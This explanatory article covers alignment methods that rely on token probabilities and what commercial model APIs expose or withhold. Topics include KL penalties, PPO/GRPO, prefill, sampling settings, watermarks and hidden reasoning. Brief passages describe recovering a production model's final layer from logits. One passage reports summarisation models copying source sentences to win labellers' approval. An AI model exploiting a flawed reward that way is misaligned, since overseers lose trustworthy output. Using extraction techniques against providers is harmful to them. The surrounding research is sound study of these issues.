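# Alignment methods that need output probabilities, and their use with API models that return only text

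## Token probabilities, KL divergence and the target of alignment

A large language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers align a model by training it or selecting among its outputs so that its responses come closer to what people want. Many alignment methods use the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read these probabilities directly. Most leading commercial models are API models, which means that the provider keeps the weights and outsiders can only send requests, often receiving only sampled text in return. How much this restriction limits a given method depends on where the method uses probabilities and for what purpose.

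### From logits to the probability of a response

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

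Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four would change nothing. Dividing all the logits by a number, called the temperature, does change the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. A token's probability at temperature 1 therefore differs from the rate at which the same model produces that token at temperature 0.5.

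The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Suppose the model continues with "all the fish". The first token has probability 0.44. Say that "the" has probability 0.8 once "all" is in place, and "fish" 0.5 after "all the". The sequence probability is then

0.44 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.176

The probability of a complete response includes one more factor, the probability of the marker that ends it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft chapter of the textbook that without this factor, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length would add up to one, and the model would define a separate distribution for every length.

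Products like this shrink fast. A 500-token response whose tokens average a probability of 0.2 has a sequence probability of about 10^-349, which is smaller than the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold. Programs therefore add logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. For "all the fish", the logprobs are -0.82, -0.22 and -0.69. They sum to about -1.74, and e^-1.74 gives back 0.176. For the 500-token response, the sum is about -805, which is easy to store.

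### Policy, reference model and reward

Alignment research takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores. The policy is the model being aligned, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is the starting model, to which the policy should stay fairly close. The reward model is a separate model or program that scores a response. In an early experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations, fitted a reward model to their choices, and then trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to score well on it. The reward can also come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*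 (2026), the objective has the same form in both cases, and only the source of the reward differs.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a reference model, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward model would not change this, because the objective does not reward variety. Ziegler and colleagues had other reasons to penalize drift from the reference model, including keeping the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

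The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For a fixed prompt, write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y and q(y) for the reference model's. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all responses. In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the policy's logprob minus the reference model's. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, since swapping p and q changes which model supplies the responses.

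Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats in one of their style tasks and 10 in the other, on continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained policy was about e^10, or 22,000, times more likely under that policy than under the reference model. They sampled at temperatures below 1 and divided the reference model's logits by the temperature before measuring anything, so that the reference distribution q was the one they drew from.

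### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, where beta is a positive number that sets the price of drift. With r(y) for the reward, it reads

Σ p(y) r(y) − beta × Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

Its optimum takes a few lines. The reward r(y) equals beta × ln exp(r(y)/beta), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−beta × Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/beta))]

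The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to get a proper distribution t:

t(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Putting t into the previous line gives

objective = beta × ln Z − beta × KL(p‖t)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the objective has exactly one maximum, at p = t, where it equals beta × ln Z. The reward-weighted distribution t is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward / beta) and renormalised.

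*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from one identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The argument needs Z to be finite, which holds for any reward with an upper limit. Dymetman traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward / beta) as the evidence.

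*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of penalising it, and derives the same family of distributions. Its beta multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the beta used here, and a large value means strong optimisation.

### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router and the reference model can give only three responses: a vague one (A) with probability 0.6, a correct but terse one (B) with 0.3, and a clear step-by-step one (C) with 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The target probabilities depend on beta. With beta at 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives target probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

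| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

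At beta = 1, the optimum scores 1.06 − 0.30, or 0.77 when computed from unrounded values, which equals ln Z. The unchanged reference model scores 0.50, and always answering with C scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

The result can be checked by subtracting beta times the log ratio, ln[t(y)/q(y)], from each response's reward. This gives 0 + 0.77 for A, 1 − 0.23 for B and 2 − 1.23 for C. All three equal 0.77, so shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange this equality to write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and their method of training on preferences starts from that expression.

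Two features of the formula help when probabilities are hard to obtain. Z cancels out of any comparison between two responses, so the ratio 0.1/0.6 and the reward difference of 2 are enough to show that C is 1.23 times as likely as A under the target. Samples can also replace the reference model's probabilities. Of 1,000 responses drawn from the reference model, about 600 will be A, 300 B and 100 C. Weighting each response by exp(reward / beta) gives shares near 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 without looking up any probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used this method to estimate the best achievable reward in a test where they knew the true reward function. It became impractical at larger divergences because samples can miss rare responses. If C had a probability of one in a million, 1,000 draws would almost certainly not include it.

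Real response spaces are far too large to list, so every practical method uses approximations. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives roughly 10^113 possible 24-token continuations. Rafailov and colleagues describe Z as computationally demanding even to estimate, and Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, call both computing Z and drawing exact samples from the target intractable.

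It therefore helps to separate defining the target from reaching it, as Korbak and colleagues do, because a method can fail at either. The sentiment policies of Ziegler and colleagues failed to reach the target: they fell well short of the estimated optimum after training on 2 million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. With their summarisation models, the problem was how the target was defined. Human labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on one dataset and 84% on the other, yet the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Getting closer to the optimum of that reward would have done little to fix the problem. Access to probabilities mainly affects how well a method reaches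 the target, and even complete access to a model's internals does not correct a bad reward.

### Levels of access

A language model can be used to sample text and to score it, which means computing the probability of a given text. Levels of access differ in how much scoring they allow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (limited internals such as log-probabilities) and white-box (activations, gradients and fine-tuning). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses the auditing of AI systems, treats access to log-probabilities as a separate type. For alignment methods, grey-box access needs to be divided further, because a full distribution over tokens and a short list of token probabilities support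 different calculations.

With weights and gradients, a user can compute the log probability of any text and how it would change with each parameter, which training requires. Full logits give the exact next-token distribution at every position. With them, a user can do any calculation on probabilities that the weights would allow, but can't train the model itself.

Top-k logprobs cover only the k most likely tokens at each position, usually 20 at most. In the four-word example, an interface with k = 2 would return -0.82 for "all" and -1.11 for "the". The user could work out that the other tokens share a probability of 0.23, but not how they divide it. The missing probabilities are a bigger problem when comparing two models. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for traces of fine-tuning in the differences between two models' logits, warns that with only five tokens from each model, the lists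 may have few or no tokens in common. The user then can't compute probability ratios for the tokens on which the models disagree most.

A user with text-only access can still estimate a probability by sampling repeatedly and counting how often a token or response appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) names repeated sampling as a fallback for closed models, though a less efficient one than scoring in a single pass. Estimating a probability to within about 10% of its value (one standard error) takes about 130 draws for "all" at 0.44 and about 470 for "all the fish" at 0.176. Direct counting is infeasible for the 500-token response at 10^-349. Prefill, where the user supplies the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there, allows an estimate one token at a time, but the number of draws grows with the length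 of the response and the errors accumulate.

### Four questions to ask of a method

The interface a method needs depends first on which model's probabilities it uses. This may be the policy, the reference model, a judge that rates responses, or a teacher that a second model should imitate. An API model can fill any of these roles. If it is only the judge and the policy is an open-weight model, the missing logprobs may matter little.

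The KL penalty averages over the policy's own samples, so the reference model has to score text it did not generate. An interface that returns logprobs only for tokens it has just generated can supply the policy's term in the log ratio but not the reference model's.

The third question is how much detail about the probabilities a method needs. Some methods need only a ratio of probabilities, in which a normaliser such as Z cancels and sometimes the model's own probabilities cancel too. Others need one number per response, the sequence logprob. The most demanding methods need the whole next-token distribution at every position, which a top-k list can at best approximate. One can estimate the KL divergence from one log ratio per sampled response, which is noisy, or from the full distributions at each position along the samples, which reduces the noise but requires all the logits.

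The last question is whether the method needs the gradients of the logprobs as well as their values. Training against the KL penalty updates the policy's parameters, so it needs the gradients of the policy's logprobs. The reference model stays fixed and only has to return logprobs, so it could be accessed through any interface that scores supplied text. The user must have the policy's weights, unless the provider runs the training.

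## What commercial interfaces return and withhold

As of late 2026, the strongest commercial models give outside users text but few or no token probabilities. These were more widely available until recently. OpenAI returned logprobs for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, and Google added them to its Gemini interface in July 2025. Anthropic's interface has no setting for them.

### Logprobs, provider by provider

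OpenAI's interface still has a logprobs setting. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, it returns the logprob of every token the model generates, plus up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Whether it works depends on reasoning, the intermediate text that recent models generate before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs users to remove logprobs, temperature and top-p from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so logprobs are never available for those two. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for GPT-6 Astra in its entry for the model's release on 3 September 2026. It is less clear whether the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can return logprobs. OpenAI's reference shows a sample response from it with an empty logprobs field, but the sample request did not ask for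 logprobs.

The rule is older than GPT-6. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

OpenAI's wording implies that logprobs work with reasoning off, and developers have obtained some. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models and found that all of them returned the logprob of the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the request asked for two or more. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives and GPT-5.4-mini returned an error. Anyone who builds a method on these logprobs should expect their availability to change.

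Google reversed its policy within about a year. Dong (2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, now failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision. The answer on the company's forum was that this was intended and that 3.x models no longer return logprobs, but it gave no reason. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

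The request format in Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still contains two logprobs fields, so a field in a provider's schema is poor evidence that a given model supports it. Google's newer interface omits the fields, according to a developer's report in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. The forum answer does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on 13 October 2026, and Google's *Content generation parameters* lists no logprobs option for any model.

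Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for requests to its Claude models, lists no field for logprobs, logit bias or the number of responses.

Users can read every logit of an open-weight model they run themselves. Most rent one from a host instead, and the host decides what to return. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, anyone could download the weights for free, but the company's own API returned an error when users requested logprobs. One 2025 survey found logprobs on 23% of the endpoints at OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. According to its *Parameters* page, OpenRouter also accepts settings that the page doesn't list and passes some of them on, so users have to test whether a setting reaches the model and has any effect.

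| Model | Logprobs | Temperature and top-p | Several responses per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No, on "newer models" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, and not guaranteed | Only with reasoning off | No, on "newer models" |
| Gemini 3.x | No | No effect on 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, on the latest models |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Defaults only | No |
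| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Full logits | Any value | Any number |

### Prefill, sampling settings and logit bias

Prefill lets users estimate some of the missing probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's reference, the user asks a multiple-choice question and starts the model's reply with "The best answer is (". The next token is then almost certain to be a letter, and the frequencies of A, B and C over repeated requests give an estimate of the model's probabilities for the three options.

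Claude's recent models no longer allow prefill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests with prefill return an error, as they did on Fable 5.1, and the same restriction applies to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026 extend the restriction to Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model for high-volume work. Anthropic recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. These are fine for controlling the format of an answer but a poor substitute for prefill in measurement, because an instruction changes the prompt, so the frequencies describe the model's behaviour on the new prompt.

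Commercial interfaces have also largely removed the temperature and top-p settings. Top-p restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. With top-p at 0.9 in the four-word example, "all", "the" and "your" add up to 0.92, so "that" can never appear. Amazon resells Claude, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's accepted values as a temperature of 1.0 or none and a top-p of 0.99 or none.

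A fixed temperature of 1 does little harm to the methods in the previous section, because sample frequencies match the model's own probabilities at that temperature. A top-p of 0.99 is a bigger problem if it also applies when the user omits the setting, as the permitted values suggest. If it removes 0.1% of the probability at an average step, the share of probability left after 500 tokens is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. Sampling would then never return about 39% of the responses that the unrestricted model would have produced, and an estimate based on counts would put their probability at zero.

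Some interfaces accept sampling settings but ignore them. Schmalbach, a software developer, cites Google's migration guide to show that two Gemini models, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, disregard temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits each draw to the k most likely tokens). OpenRouter likewise drops the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who reports results "at temperature 0.2" from such a model may have sampled at the default temperature throughout. Claude Fable 5.2 instead returns an error message for some values, which is less convenient but much safer than ignoring them silently.

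Logit bias lets a user add a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from -100, which bans the token, to 100, which forces it. Moderate values make the token more or less likely. For example, adding 2 to the logit of "that" multiplies its odds by e^2, or about 7.4, and raises its probability from 0.08 to 0.39. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit bias, logprobs and temperature among the features that reasoning models do not support. OpenAI does not include logit bias in the settings it says to remove for GPT-6, so it is unclear whether that model supports it.

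The restriction on several responses per request is mostly an inconvenience, because the user can send the same request many times instead. OpenAI's newer models reject the setting for the number of responses, even when its value is one. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language guide to model settings, lists the number of candidates as unsupported for the latest general-use Gemini models. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores a prompt it has already processed, removes most of the extra cost of repeated requests. At GPT-6.1 Sol's launch prices, the input for 100 responses to a 10,000-token prompt costs $2.00 without caching. With caching, the first request costs $0.025 and the other 99 together cost about $0.10. At 500 tokens per response, the output costs $0.50 either way, excluding any hidden reasoning.

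### When a returned logprob is the wrong number

Truncation to the top k does not prevent a user from computing the sequence probability of text the model has just generated, because the interface returns the logprob of every sampled token, even one outside the top k. If the text comes from another source and one of its tokens is not on the list, the user knows only that the token's probability is no higher than that of the last token listed, and no higher than one minus the total probability of the listed tokens. The user can then calculate an upper limit on the sequence probability, but no lower limit above zero. OpenAI warns that the list may be shorter than the user requested.

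The API's reference does not specify whether the logprobs describe the distribution before or after temperature, top-p and logit bias are applied. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" has a probability of 0.44 before the temperature is applied and 0.59 after. The text the user receives is sampled from the adjusted distribution.

The probabilities also vary from run to run. Google describes its models as mostly deterministic at temperature 0, with some variation left. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which was meant to make results repeatable but never guaranteed that they would be. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens. They traced the variation to rounding. A server processes many users' requests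 in batches, the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order.

Small errors like these add up over a response. If each token's logprob is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total for 500 tokens is off by about 0.2 nats. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by 5 nats, which is close to the KL divergence of 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one of their tasks.

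Hidden reasoning is a more basic obstacle. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and z for the reasoning trace that comes before it. The same prompt can lead to many different traces, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

An interface that returned logprobs for the visible answer would give p(y|x,z), the answer's probability given the one trace that was sampled. For example, a model judging whether a response is safe might answer "yes" with probability 0.99 after 70% of its traces and 0.02 after the other 30%. Its overall probability of answering "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A user who sends one request would see either 0.99 or 0.02, and would take the model to be nearly certain either way.

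The remedy is to send many requests and average the probabilities. Averaging the logprobs instead is an easy mistake, and in this example it gives -1.18, or a probability of 0.31. Even the correct average is hardly better than text alone. The answer is nearly settled by the end of each trace, so the returned probability is close to 0 or 1 and adds little information to the word itself. Counting "yes" answers needs only about 6% more requests for the same precision. Losing logprobs therefore matters much less for short verdicts from a reasoning model than it did for models that answered at once.

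Estimating the probability of a long answer by counting how often it appears in samples is infeasible. Summing over reasoning traces requires the probability of the same answer after many different traces, which an interface that scores only its own output cannot supply. A user with access to all the tokens could treat the trace and answer as one long response and measure the KL divergence on the pair. The result is never smaller than the divergence between the answers alone, and it can be much larger if two models reason differently but reach the same conclusions.

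Providers withhold the model's reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6, the reasoning that an application stores between turns is encrypted. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits its reasoning text unless the user asks for a summary. On Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on, and each reasoning block is valid only in the account and conversation that produced it, so users cannot substitute their own trace to see how the answer changes.

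### Watermarks and repeated samples

Every estimate from repeated sampling assumes that the samples are independent. Text watermarks, which the largest providers are now introducing to comply with the EU's AI Act, may break that assumption. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the company's method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed. An ordinary sampler picks among plausible next words with a random number, while the watermarked one computes its randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 carry marking from the start, and on 3 November the company extended the text watermark to Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

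Anthropic says the words are still random, and across many different passages they are. But if someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, the random choice of the answer's first word may come out the same each time, because the key and the preceding words don't change.

How strongly a watermark affects the choice of token depends on its design. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, reads Anthropic's materials as describing a bias toward candidate tokens with favourable scores, which leaves the other candidates some chance. This reading fits the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The sampler draws several candidates from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament, in which scores computed from the watermarking key and the preceding tokens decide each match.

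Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If the key favours "overcast" after these particular words, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so "overcast" appears with probability 0.75. A second round that also favours "overcast" raises this to 0.94. Averaged over all possible keys, the probability is still 0.5, and in this sense the watermark leaves the model's distribution unchanged. But the user samples under a single key, so in the one-round case a thousand requests would give an estimate near 0.75, with a standard error of 0.014. More requests would reduce the standard error without moving the estimate towards 0.5.

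The effect weakens as responses diverge, because different preceding words give fresh randomness. It returns wherever two responses share a stock phrase. Hidden reasoning probably helps, because a different reasoning trace changes the candidates' probabilities even where the key favors the same ones.

Google DeepMind served text watermarked with SynthID-Text to part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. But each user rated a single response, so the test doesn't show how the watermark affects best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and depends on differences among them. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested best-of-N sampling on open-weight models with two other watermarks. Keeping the best of two to four watermarked responses was enough to match or beat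 the unwatermarked model's scores. They first had to loosen one of the watermarks, which is based on a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, because its responses to a given prompt varied too little. SynthID-Text belongs to the same family, according to Anthropic, though its tournament sampling is more random.

Dathathri and colleagues also describe a safeguard that skips the watermark when the same preceding tokens have already occurred in recent responses. Anthropic does not specify whether Claude uses this safeguard across requests, how many preceding tokens it compares, or whether the hidden reasoning carries the watermark. On Sonnet 4.6, text from requests with a non-default temperature might not carry the watermark, so a user could test for its effect by comparing response frequencies at the default temperature with those just below it.

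### Reasons for withholding, and the case for access

Providers rarely explain these restrictions. The best-documented reason is that probabilities reveal facts about the model. A language model computes its tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and anyone with enough precise outputs can work out how long that list is. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this to estimate a length of about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with queries costing under $1,000. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

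One layer is a small part of a model, and the defences that Carlini and colleagues discuss include limits on logit bias and added noise, which would leave logprobs usable for many purposes. The leak alone therefore does not explain why providers would remove logprobs completely. Competition is a likelier motive. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor that text. Anthropic's safety classifiers have a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction". Logprobs would also help rivals who train their own models on a provider's outputs, since a list of 20 probabilities carries more information than one sampled word.

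Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak they had found could help hold providers accountable, because full outputs would let customers tell when a provider has changed a model without notice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue more broadly that auditors who see only outputs can miss failures that internal access would expose. They propose limiting the security risk of internal access by technical, physical and legal means, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

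A provider could withhold precise probabilities from most paying customers, as the leakage findings suggest it should, and still give them to a few vetted outsiders for auditing. Anthropic already vets organisations for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 that it reserves for verified users, but they face the same limits on prefill and sampling settings as everyone else.

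## Training with a KL penalty, and fine-tuning run by the provider

The usual way to bring a model closer to the reward-weighted distribution is to train it. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Two common algorithms for language models are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that needs fewer computing resources. Both can use logprobs from three versions of the model: the current policy, the slightly older copy that generated the samples, and the reference model.

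### One update of PPO or GRPO

To start an update, the older copy, called the old policy, writes several responses to each prompt. The DeepSeekMath run drew 64 per question. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes a training loop in which the sampler also records the logprob of every token it draws. A reward model or a checking program then scores the responses, which requires only their text.

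Next, the trainer calculates each response's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the expected score. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score. GRPO instead compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones get -0.58 each. Because GRPO doesn't need the second network, it holds two models in memory instead of three, the policy and the reference model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

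The trainer now runs the policy on the sampled text and computes each token's logprob together with its gradient, which describes how the logprob would change with a small change in each weight. This is the first use of a logprob. The trainer multiplies the gradient by the advantage and moves the weights accordingly, so the tokens of the correct response become more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The logarithm comes from a rule of calculus. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p, so

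gradient of Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few dozen samples can estimate it.

The second use of output probabilities is to compute a ratio between the new and old policies. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several steps on the same batch, and after the first step the policy differs from the model that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If a token's logprob has risen from -1.00 to -0.70, the ratio is e^0.30, or 1.35.

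Both algorithms also clip the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 does not increase the objective further, so its gradient drops to zero. The clip does not apply above 1.2 when the advantage is negative, and the gradient keeps lowering the token's probability. The DeepSeekMath run took only one step per batch, so the ratio was exactly 1 and the update reduced to the advantage times the gradient of the logprob.

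The third use is the penalty against the reference model. PPO usually subtracts beta × (policy logprob − reference logprob) from the reward at each token. If the two logprobs are -0.70 and -1.20 and beta is 0.04, the deduction is 0.02. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss and uses a different estimate of the KL divergence that is never negative. For the same token, the estimate is e^-0.5 + 0.5 − 1, or 0.107. Multiplying it by 0.04, the beta used in the DeepSeekMath run, gives a penalty of 0.004.

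### Why logprobs alone would not be enough

If a provider returned every logit, a user could calculate the gradient of the sampled token's logprob with respect to those logits. In the four-word example from the first section, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. If "all" is sampled, the gradient is 0.56 for its own logit (one minus its probability) and -0.33, -0.15 and -0.08 for the other three (minus their probabilities).

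Training can change a model's logits only by changing its weights. The trainer has to compute how each weight affects the logits, working backwards through every layer using the weights and the intermediate results, and then save the new weights. An API for sending prompts allows neither step, so outsiders could not have run GRPO on GPT-4o even when OpenAI returned logprobs for it.

The trainer needs only the logprob values from the old policy and the reference model. The reference model is nearly always a copy of the policy from before training, so anyone who can train the policy already has it.

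### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a developer who has the weights can get the wrong logprobs. Most training systems use a fast serving engine such as vLLM to generate responses and a separate training engine to compute gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two engines can assign quite different probabilities to the same token with the same weights. In extreme cases, one engine assigns a probability of 1 and the other assigns 0.

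*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of the damage, comparing vLLM with a sampling engine whose logprobs match the trainer's exactly. With the matching engine, a 30-billion-parameter model reached a validation reward of 0.534 on competition mathematics. With vLLM and no other change, the reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. In a test on a smaller model, the logprobs of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction during the first ten steps, falling when the advantage was positive or rising when it was negative. No tokens did this when the engines matched.

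In the GRPO experiments, training reward stayed around 0.93 with matching engines. With mismatched engines, it dropped to about 0.4 when the trainer used the old policy's logprobs as recorded by the sampler, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. In the recomputed case, estimates of the KL divergence between the current and old policies looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

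Averaging over tokens hides the problem because a few tokens cause most of it. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a collapse often starts with one or a few tokens that have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as little as 0.01 in the trainer. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differ by about 0.001 on average.

The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is unstable. If p is the trainer's probability and the trainer's odds for the token are d times the sampler's, the ratio is

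p + (1 − p) × d

When d is 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1, but only 1.01 for a token with probability 0.99. A few large disagreements on unlikely tokens can therefore dominate an update. In their measurements, the full correction made the upper bound on the squared error more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Capping the ratio helps. They propose a cap that gets tighter as p rises, and it had the best average score of the corrections they tried on three models. All three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. These models are especially vulnerable to such disagreements because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through.

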